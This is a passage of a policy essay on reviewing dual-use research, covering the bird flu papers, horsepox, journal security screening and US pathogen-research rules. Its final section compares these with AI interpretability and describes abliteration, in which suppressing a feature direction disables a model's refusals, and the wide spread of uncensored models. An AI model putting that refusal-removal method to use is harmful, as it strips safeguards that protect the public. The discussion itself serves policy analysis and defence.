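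The dispute also led the US government to adopt policies for reviewing such research before publication. The board itself saw few papers. Harris reproduces an NIH list from July 2016 with only six: the two on 1918 flu, the two on bird flu, a comparison of smallpox genomes from 2005 and an anthrax vaccine study from 2011. The board thought the vaccine study had scientific flaws and, once its authors fixed them, would probably raise no serious security concerns. Journals eventually published all six.

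### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government, unlike the NSABB, had the legal power to block a paper. It told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send the manuscript to an American journal, because doing so would count as exporting dual-use technology under a European Union regulation. Fouchier applied for the licence and received it, but the government had established that it might refuse one for a later paper.

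Erasmus Medical Centre challenged the licence requirement in court. *Improving biosecurity* (2013), a report by the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), records that it lost in 2013. In July 2015, an appeal court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a government may require a licence for a scientific paper. The Trench, a website on disarmament, asked whether the annulment put the whole debate back where it had started.

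Export rules exempt basic scientific research, but Charatsis found in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the scope of this exemption was disputed in both Europe and the United States. A regulator could argue that a method for making a virus spread more easily is too practical to be basic research, while a virologist could reply that the purpose was to understand how viruses spread.

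Harris sees some merit in export licences, because they give officials an orderly way to decide who may receive sensitive details. But the National Academies note that American export rules don't cover exchanges between US citizens inside the country. Most unclassified results also become exempt from the main set of rules once they are published, so a scientist may need a licence to share a sensitive result with a few foreign colleagues but not to publish it.

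### Why the details were hard to withhold

Kennedy's argument in 2005 relied on a Reagan administration directive that bars the government from restricting federally funded research unless it is classified or a law provides otherwise. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that, in practice, the government could either let the journals publish the bird flu papers or classify them, and that classification was unrealistic because the teams had done the work in ordinary, unclassified laboratories. The NSABB first recommended a middle course, which was to publish the conclusions and share the details privately.

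Nobody had a system for sharing the details privately, and in March 2012 the board asked the government to create one quickly. *Nature* decided that year that, as a general policy, it would not remove key findings from a paper or send them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, later asked who would hold the missing data, who would decide which scientists could see it, and how a university could keep it confidential. He also worried that others couldn't check the results.

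The arrangement that IBBIS now runs for redesigned toxin sequences has a custodian and a committee that reviews applications, which answers the first two of Campbell's questions. It came more than a decade too late for the bird flu papers. Confidentiality would also have been harder to maintain for them, because health laboratories in many countries monitor bird flu and might have needed to know which mutations to look for.

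By December 2011, the researchers, their colleagues, the journals and the board also knew the details. More people learned them at the WHO meeting. Everyone else could learn from news reports that H5N1 could be made to spread between ferrets, and this alone might encourage another team to try. Two teams had already succeeded at about the same time, which suggests that a third could have done so without reading either paper.

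Some experts have proposed only a delay rather than permanent secrecy, including Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, who suggested "slowing down access to dangerous information temporarily". A delay can be worthwhile if someone uses the time to prepare a vaccine or improve monitoring. The bird flu dispute delayed Fouchier's paper by about half a year, but most of the public argument during those months was about whether to publish.

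### The botulinum "type H" report

In 2013, researchers at California's health department published two papers about a botulinum toxin from an infant with botulism. In tests on mice, existing antitoxins failed to neutralise it, including one that the US Army had developed against all seven known types. The researchers concluded that they had found an eighth type, H, for which there was no treatment. They consulted several federal agencies and decided to withhold the toxin's gene sequence until someone developed an antitoxin. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed to publish the papers without the sequence.

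This was the outcome the NSABB had first wanted for bird flu, but it was much easier to arrange here because only one team had the data, that team wanted to withhold it, and the journal cooperated. The reasoning was also sound given what they knew, since publishing the sequence of an untreatable poison could help an attacker long before anyone had a cure.

But the toxin was less of a threat than the original team had believed, because a treatment did exist. Genetic analysis showed that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, and in 2015 researchers reported that existing antitoxin could neutralise it. The team was still right that it was harder to treat. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a review of the field, reports that existing antitoxins worked less well on it than on the reference toxins, by a factor of between 20 and more than 500, depending on the product.

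Withholding the gene's sequence probably slowed this correction, because other laboratories could not compare the gene with known ones without it, and that comparison revealed the hybrid. It is hard to say how much time they lost, since testing an antitoxin also requires a sample of the toxin, which few laboratories can handle. Still, for well over a year, doctors and health officials had reason to think they had no treatment for a lethal toxin when they had at least a partial one. Withholding the sequence may therefore have reduced safety as well as slowed research.

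### Horsepox

On January 19, 2018, the journal *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans describing how they made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox doesn't cause disease in humans and had not been seen in the wild since the 1980s, but it is related to smallpox. The journal's own committee for dual-use research reviewed and cleared the manuscript, and the NSABB played no part in the decision.

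Noyce and Evans, who did the experiments, agreed with their critics that any method for assembling horsepox could also be used to build smallpox. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), they argued that the world had to face this risk in any case, because other researchers had already made poliovirus from scratch in 2002. They thought the technology could probably make any virus, and that locking up the last smallpox samples could no longer guarantee that the disease would stay extinct.

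Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, replied that the paper lowered the technical hurdles to making smallpox and that its benefits did not justify this. The disagreement is about how much easier the paper made the task than it would otherwise have been. Experts already knew that synthesising a large virus was possible in principle, but a published method that works saves the next team from repeating earlier failures. How much work it saves is difficult to judge without knowing how many failures there were and who else would have got past them.

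The benefits were also disputed. The American company Tonix had funded the work as a step towards a new smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case for such a vaccine weak and the business case weaker. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, were more cautious and used the episode to discuss how hard it is to forecast a discovery's risks or benefits.

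A journal committee is poorly placed to settle a question like this. It can check whether a method is new and clearly described, but it would need market research to judge a vaccine's commercial prospects and intelligence reports to judge who might want smallpox. US policies on dual-use research apply only where the government provides money, so they did not cover this privately funded work. The journal's review was therefore one of the few checks on the work, and it took place after the researchers had made the virus.

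### How many papers journals flag and reject

Publishers have released some figures on their screening. Rappert gives them for the journals of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) and for the publisher of *Nature*, and Campbell gave the National Academies a more recent count for *Nature* itself.

| Publisher and period | Manuscripts | Flagged for security review | Rejected for security reasons |
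|---|---|---|---|
| ASM journals, a sample after the 2003 agreement | 16,000 | 3 | 0 |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology, 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| *Nature*, 2015–2016 | Not reported | 6 | 0 |

The two complete rows give rates of about one flagged manuscript in 5,300 and one in 2,600. ASM's record is more informative because its process is unusually thorough. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes how software searches each manuscript for dangerous pathogens and key phrases, and people check it against a set of questions. The editor-in-chief examines anything that either check flags, sometimes with a committee that includes current and former NSABB members. As of early 2023, ASM had never rejected a manuscript or removed material from one because of dual-use concerns.

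*One Study, Two Paths* reports that only 7.7% of the 155 life-science journals that responded to a survey had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use". In a separate 2011 survey cited by Harris, 11 of 127 editors had any experience of security review, although nearly three-quarters agreed that they had a duty to consider security threats. If a journal reports that it has rejected no dangerous papers, the reason may be that it doesn't check for them.

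Published counts of papers rejected on security grounds leave out some cases. ASM's editors cited a study of 127 editors-in-chief, none of whom had refused a paper on security grounds alone. In *Dual-Use Research of Concern (DURC) Review at American Society for Microbiology Journals*, Nightingale replied with a counterexample from a 2008 meeting, where an editor described rejecting one paper on ways to prevent tests from detecting smallpox and another that modelled anthrax attacks. The smallpox paper's author refused to change it to the editor's satisfaction, and another journal then published it.

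That outcome is a problem for any system in which journals decide separately. At the 2011 meeting with the NSABB, editors discussed whether one of them should warn another about a rejected paper and concluded it depended on the case. Almost all of them thought a single policy for all journals would be problematic. A rejection may therefore only move a paper to a journal that screens papers less strictly.

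In 2003, many scientists worried that security review would turn into broad censorship. The low rejection rate shows that this hasn't happened at these journals, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the review works. A publisher that received 10,000 harmless papers would report zero rejections, and so would one that received 10,000 papers and failed to recognise the five it should have withheld.

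Counting rejections also misses milder interventions. The bird flu papers changed between the NSABB's two votes, and the "type H" papers appeared without a gene sequence, but both cases count as publications. Some researchers hold back before they submit to a journal. In a 2007 survey of American scientists that Rappert describes, nearly one in six said that worries about bioterrorism had led them to change what they studied, whom they worked with or how they communicated their work. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people worried about bioterrorism were probably more likely to answer.

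Better records would help to separate these explanations, but few exist. The National Academies found that nobody collects figures across journals on papers that editors reject or modify for security reasons. *The Biorisk Management Casebook* (Greene, Brink and colleagues, 2023) found that organisations that fund, conduct or publish biology research rarely documented their risk reviews formally and were reluctant to share how they did them. The researchers approached 33 organisations, of which 22 replied and eight ended up with a published case study.

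The number of flagged papers also depends heavily on who does the flagging. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) screened about 52,700 papers posted on bioRxiv, a website for biology papers not yet reviewed by a journal. A keyword search selected 2,361, and GPT-4.1 scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent. It flagged 232, including 114 that met at least one criterion for dual use research of concern. If the same share held for all 2,361, about 270 would meet at least one criterion, or 0.5% of the 52,700. That is more than ten times the rate at which *Nature*'s publisher flagged manuscripts.

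The gap shows that a publisher could report far more or far fewer concerns about the same research by changing its threshold. It doesn't show that the publisher missed nine out of ten dangerous papers, because the model read only titles and abstracts, no group of experts checked its flags at scale, and a second model gave the same papers much lower scores. A flag also meant only that a paper contained relevant technical information, while an editor would ask whether the paper made a serious attack easier.

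Preprint sites such as bioRxiv also weaken journal review. An editor at PNAS asked the National Academies' committee what a journal should do about a paper that is already online. If the journal rejects it for security reasons, the details stay public, and the rejection may draw attention to them. BioRxiv checks submissions, but Sharma and colleagues say it favours speed over the more thorough assessment typical of journals. A dangerous result can therefore become public before anyone with security expertise has read it.

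## How the United States reviewed risky biology experiments

By the time a journal receives a dangerous manuscript, the experiment has already been done, so the Fink report recommended reviewing risky experiments before they began. From 2012, the United States government required early review of some of the work it paid for, and it then rewrote the rules several times. The early versions covered few experiments, and almost none of those reached the most thorough federal review. The latest version covers far more, but scientists complain that it's hard to tell which experiments it forbids.

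### Fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment

The government issued its first policy on dual use research of concern (DURC) on March 29, 2012, while the NSABB was still debating the bird flu papers. According to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. Federal agencies had to check the research they funded or conducted for work of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) noted that a review would usually lead to a plan to reduce the risk, but if milder measures were not enough, the government could classify the research or stop funding it.

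A second policy, issued in September 2014, made universities and other research institutions responsible for the first review. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure. Researchers identified work that the policy might cover, their institution assessed it and wrote a plan to reduce the risk, and the funding agency approved the plan. The policy applied to any institution that took federal money for life science and worked with a listed agent, even if someone else paid for the project.

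HHS justified this arrangement by saying that institutions know their own research best. That is true, but a university receives part of its income from the grants it is judging, and its reviewers may work alongside the applicant.

### The funding pause and the 2017 framework

In the autumn of 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. Such work is often called gain-of-function research, a loose term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Accidents at federal laboratories had added to concern about this research. That June, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing the bacteria were dead, and in July researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox in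 a cold room.

NIH identified 21 projects with experiments that the pause covered. During the pause, the government asked the NSABB and others for advice. In 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra review.

HHS adopted that approach in 2017 in a framework usually called P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"). It applied to proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans, and it counted as enhanced if someone had increased either property. The framework excluded pathogens found in nature, surveillance work and vaccine development.

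The funding agency, in practice NIH, decided whether a proposal met this description. If so, it sent the proposal to a review group within HHS, which applied eight criteria. Reviewers asked, for instance, whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the researchers would communicate their results responsibly. The group then gave nonbinding advice to the agency, which could fund the work, add conditions or turn it down.

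Lynn Klotz and Gregory Koblentz, two biological weapons specialists, found the principles reasonable but thought HHS could strengthen the review process, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Three reviews in five years

By September 2022, the HHS group had reviewed three proposals, all for influenza research and all from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH. Two were bird flu projects that NIH had funded in 2013 and then paused. The group approved them in 2018, and NIAID added the reporting requirements the group had recommended. The group found the third proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, but NIH funded it only after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. The third case looks like a success, since the project went ahead without its most dangerous part.

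Three reviews in five years could mean that such experiments are rare, as the NSABB had expected, or that funding agencies failed to refer them. GAO could not rule out missed referrals, because the HHS group saw only what the agencies sent.

The framework also did not define "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean that an enhanced pathogen was more likely than not, and others that it was certain. A researcher who thought an experiment had a 30% chance of producing a virus that could start a pandemic would not have to refer it under either reading, although most people would want someone to look at it. Officials at HHS and the CDC agreed that a clearer standard would help. NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were already well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance advising staff to refer a proposal if in doubt.

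Funding agencies also chose which proposals to refer, decided what to do with the advice and monitored the research. An agency that has already judged a project scientifically promising has some reason to want it to go ahead. GAO did not count this among the framework's main shortcomings, and it noted that a NIAID committee made the referral decisions after an initial check by staff. But that committee was part of the institute that wanted to fund the work.

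GAO was more critical of the secrecy. HHS did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied the eight criteria, so GAO could not tell whether the group had the expertise it needed. HHS officials said that people had threatened staff they believed were involved in gain-of-function research, and that proposals contain confidential ideas. GAO accepted both concerns but thought HHS could describe the reviewers' expertise and methods without exposing anyone. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations to define the phrase and disclose more. GAO still listed both as open in March 2025, more than two years later.

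In Senate testimony, Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, defended the US review system as imperfect but arguably the most rigorous oversight of pathogen research in the world. Even if that is right, the system could still miss experiments it was meant to catch.

### Research that the rules left out

SARS-CoV-2 exposed a weakness in rules based on lists. The 15 agents in the DURC policies all came from the longer list of the Federal Select Agent Program, under which the CDC registers and inspects laboratories that hold certain pathogens. The CDC did not add SARS-CoV-2 to that list during the pandemic. If it had, laboratories would have had to report every positive patient sample, and only registered laboratories could have done much of the work on treatments. The law let officials waive such requirements in an emergency for at most 60 days.

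In April 2021, an official at a research institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned work that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. That November, the CDC added hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the original SARS virus to its list. In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a study in which they had combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2. The new entry did not cover this fairly similar experiment because the CDC had kept the entry narrow to avoid disrupting the response to the pandemic.

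The 2017 framework had no list, but its definition was still narrow because it focused on pathogens that were "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. In early 2023, the NSABB warned in a draft report that too much emphasis on these pathogens could lead reviewers to overlook some research. The board wanted to include pathogens that are only moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*.

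Privately funded research was a larger gap, because the framework applied only to requests for HHS money. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research on enhanced pathogens private funders supported, though the officials who designed the policy had understood that the government paid for most of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that no overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security. The Select Agent Program is a partial exception because it covers private laboratories that hold listed agents. In 2009, GAO recommended that a single body regularly evaluate the country's high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed and nobody carried it out.

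### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

The best-known argument about which research should have been reviewed under these rules concerns an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

NIH officials told GAO that the proposal fell outside the 2017 framework. Nobody had shown that the newly found bat viruses could infect humans, so they did not count as potential pandemic pathogens, and NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. But when EcoHealth reported in the grant's second year that it had built hybrids of SARS-like viruses, NIH required it to stop work on any hybrid that grew faster than its parent virus by more than a set amount. EcoHealth has denied that it carried out gain-of-function research.

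Critics argue that NIH kept paying for gain-of-function research on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan during the 2014 pause, and that the HHS panel should have reviewed that research after 2017 but never did (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*).

Both sides agree that the panel didn't review the grant, but they disagree about whether it should have. NIH has the stronger case on the wording of the rules, because the definition required a virus likely to spread and cause serious disease in humans. The critics have a good argument about the purpose of the rules. NIH chose growth as a warning sign because it lacked data on how virulent or transmissible the new hybrids were, and that uncertainty would also have been a good reason to ask for an outside opinion.

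NIH later found that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored its partners, and moved to end that part of the grant. That finding doesn't show that the research caused the pandemic. The bat viruses in the Wuhan studies were only distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from.

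### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024, the White House merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy with two categories. Category 1 was dual use research of concern, and Category 2 was research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy would require special review for more experiments than before, but fewer than under an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that the policy deserved an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get details of the risky research.

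Funding agencies still decided which experiments needed department-level review. NIH automatically refused to fund either category of research in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

President Trump ordered officials to replace this policy in May 2025, a year after its release. Executive Order 14292 ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. The order suspended such research elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Two days later, NIH stopped considering new grants for this research, and in June it announced that it would end or suspend existing grants.

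The order's definition was hard to apply. Experts told the journal *Science* that it was vague and could be broad enough to stop useful, low-risk studies, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. One university's safety committee could not settle whether the definition covered a project to adapt HIV to infect monkeys, and the university told NIH about the project in case it did. UNT Health's *July 16 2025 IBC Meeting minutes* (2025) record that NIH replied within days, on July 1, that the project did not qualify.

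In July 2025, NIH suspended 40 projects, and both sides of the debate objected. About half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Some were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. Britschgi reports that the list included almost no research on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and strong opponent of gain-of-function research, said dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu belonged on it, and accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report them. His account of their motives is only an allegation. But it is at least odd that the list had so many tuberculosis studies and so little virology, given that people feared a pandemic virus.

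The order set a deadline of September 2, 2025, for the new policy. The White House missed it, along with an August deadline for new rules on synthetic DNA. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy for NIH before losing the job that August, saw no practical reason for the delay. Nickels said officials had argued about how much the public should see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds. The new policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the suspension remained in force throughout the delay.

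### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces all of the earlier DURC and P3CO rules. It bars federal funding for work on a biological agent if the work aims at one of seven outcomes, produces one or carries a substantial risk of doing so, and could also do serious harm to society. The outcomes are:

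- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life
- disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
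- creating or rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent

These are nearly the same as the seven kinds of experiment in the 2012 policy. Under that policy, they led to a review if the work used one of 15 agents, whereas now they can rule out federal funding for work on any agent. 虎嗅网 gives the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus as an example of research the government will no longer fund. The NSABB had recommended publishing that work in 2005.

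A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could result in one of the outcomes. The government can fund it once an outside body has checked that it does not fall under the ban. The policy defines "potential" more clearly than P3CO defined "reasonably anticipated". Research qualifies only if experts in the field would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely doesn't count.

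The policy does not define "substantial risk", although this is what separates a forbidden experiment from one that needs review. If experts see a 5% chance that a virus will become more transmissible, the chance is clearly more than trivial, but reviewers could disagree about whether it is substantial. The consequences for society are also open to interpretation. They range from the uncontrolled spread of a disease to trade losses, and can include an information hazard, so knowledge alone may count as a harm. Reviewers should also weigh an experiment's possible contribution to new treatments and vaccines.

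The policy also bars funding for life science research in countries of concern, whatever the experiment. For research in other countries, the funding agency must first check the risk and the quality of local oversight.

### Attestations, outside review and penalties

Before applying for a grant, the lead researcher must state in writing whether the work meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits. The committee needs at least five members, none with a conflict of interest in the research. If an agency wants to fund potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher and committee must also write a full assessment and a plan to prevent the forbidden outcomes.

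A single review body for the whole government then makes a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. It can use a faster procedure, which takes 30 days or less, in an emergency or for research critical to national security. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. This should remove much of the secrecy that GAO criticised. The body's independence is less certain, because the funding agencies set it up, its members include government officials, and the agencies still make the final decision on each grant.

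Each year the review body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of researchers' statements that a project does not qualify, but the policy sets no minimum. If the review body audited the full 25%, a researcher who made three false statements would have a 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% chance of facing at least one audit.

Researchers must keep assessing their work after it begins. If an experiment may meet the definition of the forbidden research, they must stop immediately and tell their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their current grants and up to five years of federal life-science funding. The government may also treat a researcher's violation as the institution's, so a large university could put many other projects at risk by approving one doubtful experiment. Institutions had a financial reason to approve risky work under the old rules,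 but they may now have a stronger one to refuse borderline experiments.

The policy reaches some privately funded research. Institutions that take federal money for life science must assess all their work in the field and report once a year on relevant projects funded from other sources. The government only encourages institutions without federal money to do the same, though refusing could affect their chances of getting such money later. A working group will consider laws or other measures for privately funded research that the policy doesn't cover.

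### Publication and computer-based research

The 2026 policy gives no official the power to block a paper. If a journal asks authors to identify research covered by the policy, the authors must describe their precautions, any limits their funding places on sharing information, and the status of their institution's review. The policy suggests that journals consider stricter review for such manuscripts but doesn't require it. ASPR, the part of HHS responsible for emergency preparedness, describes the policy as "not intended to impede researchers' ability to conduct or publish" basic or applied research.

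The government can still restrict information through grants. A plan to reduce risk may include warning a journal before submission or controlling who receives the results, and researchers must follow the approved plan. This lets the government settle some questions about publication before there are results to publish, which avoids part of the difficulty it faced with the bird flu papers.

Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, remains eligible for funding unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. The other rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that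 the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects. The policy also gives the monitoring group no deadline and no power to stop a project.

### Complaints from both directions

ASPR presents the policy as a single clear standard in place of "multiple, complex and subjective policies", but many scientists find it unclear. Lipsitch, who had welcomed the 2024 rules, said officials could apply the new ones in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

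The microbiology society ASM warned that the broad categories would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. ASM's opposition is unsurprising, since it represents the scientists whose funding is at stake. Lipsitch's doubts are harder to dismiss because he wanted tighter rules.

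The delays are well documented. The two bird flu projects that NIH paused in 2014 waited until 2018 for approval. The 40 projects suspended in July 2025 were still on hold a year later, including tuberculosis studies that few people would call a pandemic threat. Nobody has measured what medicine lost through these delays. The benefit is equally hard to measure because there is no record of the accidents that were prevented.

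There is little evidence yet on how the 2026 policy works. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of July 28, keeps flagged projects on hold until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives 90 days to set up the body, a period that ended on October 18. It gives 180 days for the guidance in one place and 120 in another, and NIH adopted the shorter period, which ended on November 17. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, a list with entries up to November 16, still advised institutions to watch for the guidance. The list's last entry came a day before the deadline, so it doesn't show that NIH missed the deadline. But by then NIH had kept some projects on hold for about 16 months without giving researchers a working procedure for getting approval.

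## What carries over from biology to interpretability

Reviewers of pathogen research are trying to prevent an outcome that could kill millions of people, and causing it requires a laboratory. Removing a model's refusals requires only a computer and a copy of the weights, and the potential harm depends on what the model can do. Some differences between the two fields weaken the case for reviewing interpretability papers, and others strengthen it.

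### Skill and materials

Repeating the work in a paper on a dangerous virus takes cells, reagents, equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of whether AI could make up for missing skill. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from genetic material. AI help did not substantially increase the number who completed the procedures. The researchers estimated that it made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so it may have helped a lot or even hindered slightly.

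AI helped novices much more with work they could do on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such biology tasks as novices with only the internet. It also cites critics who think the practical barrier in the laboratory is overstated.

Abliteration is done entirely on a computer, so a published method takes an attacker further than a virology paper would. Biology also has checkpoints after publication, such as DNA manufacturers that screen orders. Nobody checks a person who edits a small model at home, although companies that rent out hardware could check people who edit the largest ones. An interpretability reviewer who misses a dangerous paper therefore has fewer later checks to rely on than a biology reviewer does.

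Abliteration gives an attacker a model that will help with harmful requests. Someone who asks it for help with a virus still needs a laboratory, so the skill barrier that protects the public in biology still gives some protection against biological misuse of an edited model. It gives little protection against hacking, because an attacker can often carry out a cyberattack from the same computer they used to ask for help.

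### Copying and repair

A virus can spread on its own once someone has made it, but each new laboratory that wants to work with it has to obtain it or make it again, whereas an edited model is a file that people can copy and download. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories on Hugging Face connected with removing safeguards, of which 3,471 held original edited models and 8,164 held compressed copies. It also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of the use of such models in crime, found an average of 15,461 downloads per model. Reviewing tools and edited models after release is therefore nearly useless, and a review before release has to be quick enough that researchers will wait for it.

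Defenders can't always use what they learn from a paper. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so research on how to make a pathogen may do little for defence. Their extreme case is nuclear engineering in the 1960s. A blueprint for a centrifuge to enrich uranium for a bomb doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Research on removing refusals has a similar problem when people have already downloaded the model, because the developer can't fix their copies.

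But in both fields, defenders can also protect the target. A vaccine protects people no matter who has the virus, just as a browser update protects users no matter who has the model. The update usually takes far less time than the vaccine. Delaying publication is therefore more promising against attacks on particular software that someone can repair in the meantime. It does less against scams or harassment, where there is nothing specific to repair.

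### The worst outcome

Biologists accept slow reviews partly because the worst case is so bad. Suppose that publishing a paper adds one chance in 100,000 of a disaster. If the disaster is a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is 100, and a year's delay could easily be worthwhile. If it is a cyberattack that kills 50 people, the expected number is 0.0005, and almost any delay to useful research would do more harm than it prevents. This calculation leaves out fraud, harassment and other smaller but more frequent harms, which are probably a larger part of the damage from models that don't refuse requests.

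The danger of an interpretability finding can also change after publication. A paper on a virus mostly applies to that virus and its relatives, but the method that Arditi and colleagues tested on the chat models of 2024 also worked on GLM-5.3, which can build attacks on browsers. A reviewer in 2024 would have had to guess what models developers would release two years later. By contrast, a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights can test the model's current capabilities. This makes reviewing weights more promising than reviewing papers.

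### Funding and foresight

Governments have been able to regulate pathogen research largely because they fund so much of it. Funding for interpretability is more mixed. Barez and colleagues, for example, work at universities, companies such as Anthropic and Martian, and nonprofits such as EleutherAI. Experiments on small open models are also cheap enough that a researcher may not need a grant. Conditions on public grants would cover some academic work and miss most of the rest.

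*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) makes a good case for early review of AI models trained on biological data. Most developers of these models are academics, so funders can influence them. Many of the models also have a narrow purpose that is known from the start. EVEscape, for instance, was built to predict which mutations let a virus escape the immune system, and a reviewer could see that risk in the proposal. Controls at later stages have been weak. The paper cites an analysis of more than 1,100 such models, fewer than 1.5% of which had any safeguard against misuse.

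They contrast these models with general-purpose AI, whose dangerous abilities emerge without anyone intending them. Interpretability findings are often unintended too. The refusal experiment, for instance, was not in the team's original plan. But the contrast with biology is smaller in practice than in theory. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research*, a review of dual-use risks, notes that many concerns about biology papers also appear only at publication.

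Researchers can prepare for a result they can't foresee by deciding early what they would do about it, provided they can recognise it when they see it. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) presents a tool that examines how deeply a model's refusals on biology are rooted in its internal features. The tool's scores could help an attacker find prompts that get past refusals, so its licence prohibits harmful use and access to the most sensitive prompts requires a signed statement. The paper also recommends that anyone who finds a new exploitable mechanism with the tool should tell the model's developer before publishing. Its example is a feature direction that someone could suppress to disable refusal, which closely resembles the result that Arditi and colleagues published two years earlier.

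### Four principles for pathogen data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (February 2026), Doni Bloomfield and colleagues discuss the data used to train biological AI models and try to learn from decades of American research oversight. They cite evidence that leaving viral data out of a model's training makes it worse at tasks involving viruses, and that adding the data afterwards restores some of the ability.

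The proposal sorts biological data into five levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. The highest, BDL-4, covers data that could teach a model how to make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. For the upper levels, approved researchers would run their code inside a secure system and take out only results that someone had checked. The restrictions would apply only to new data, and officials would lift them for a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak.

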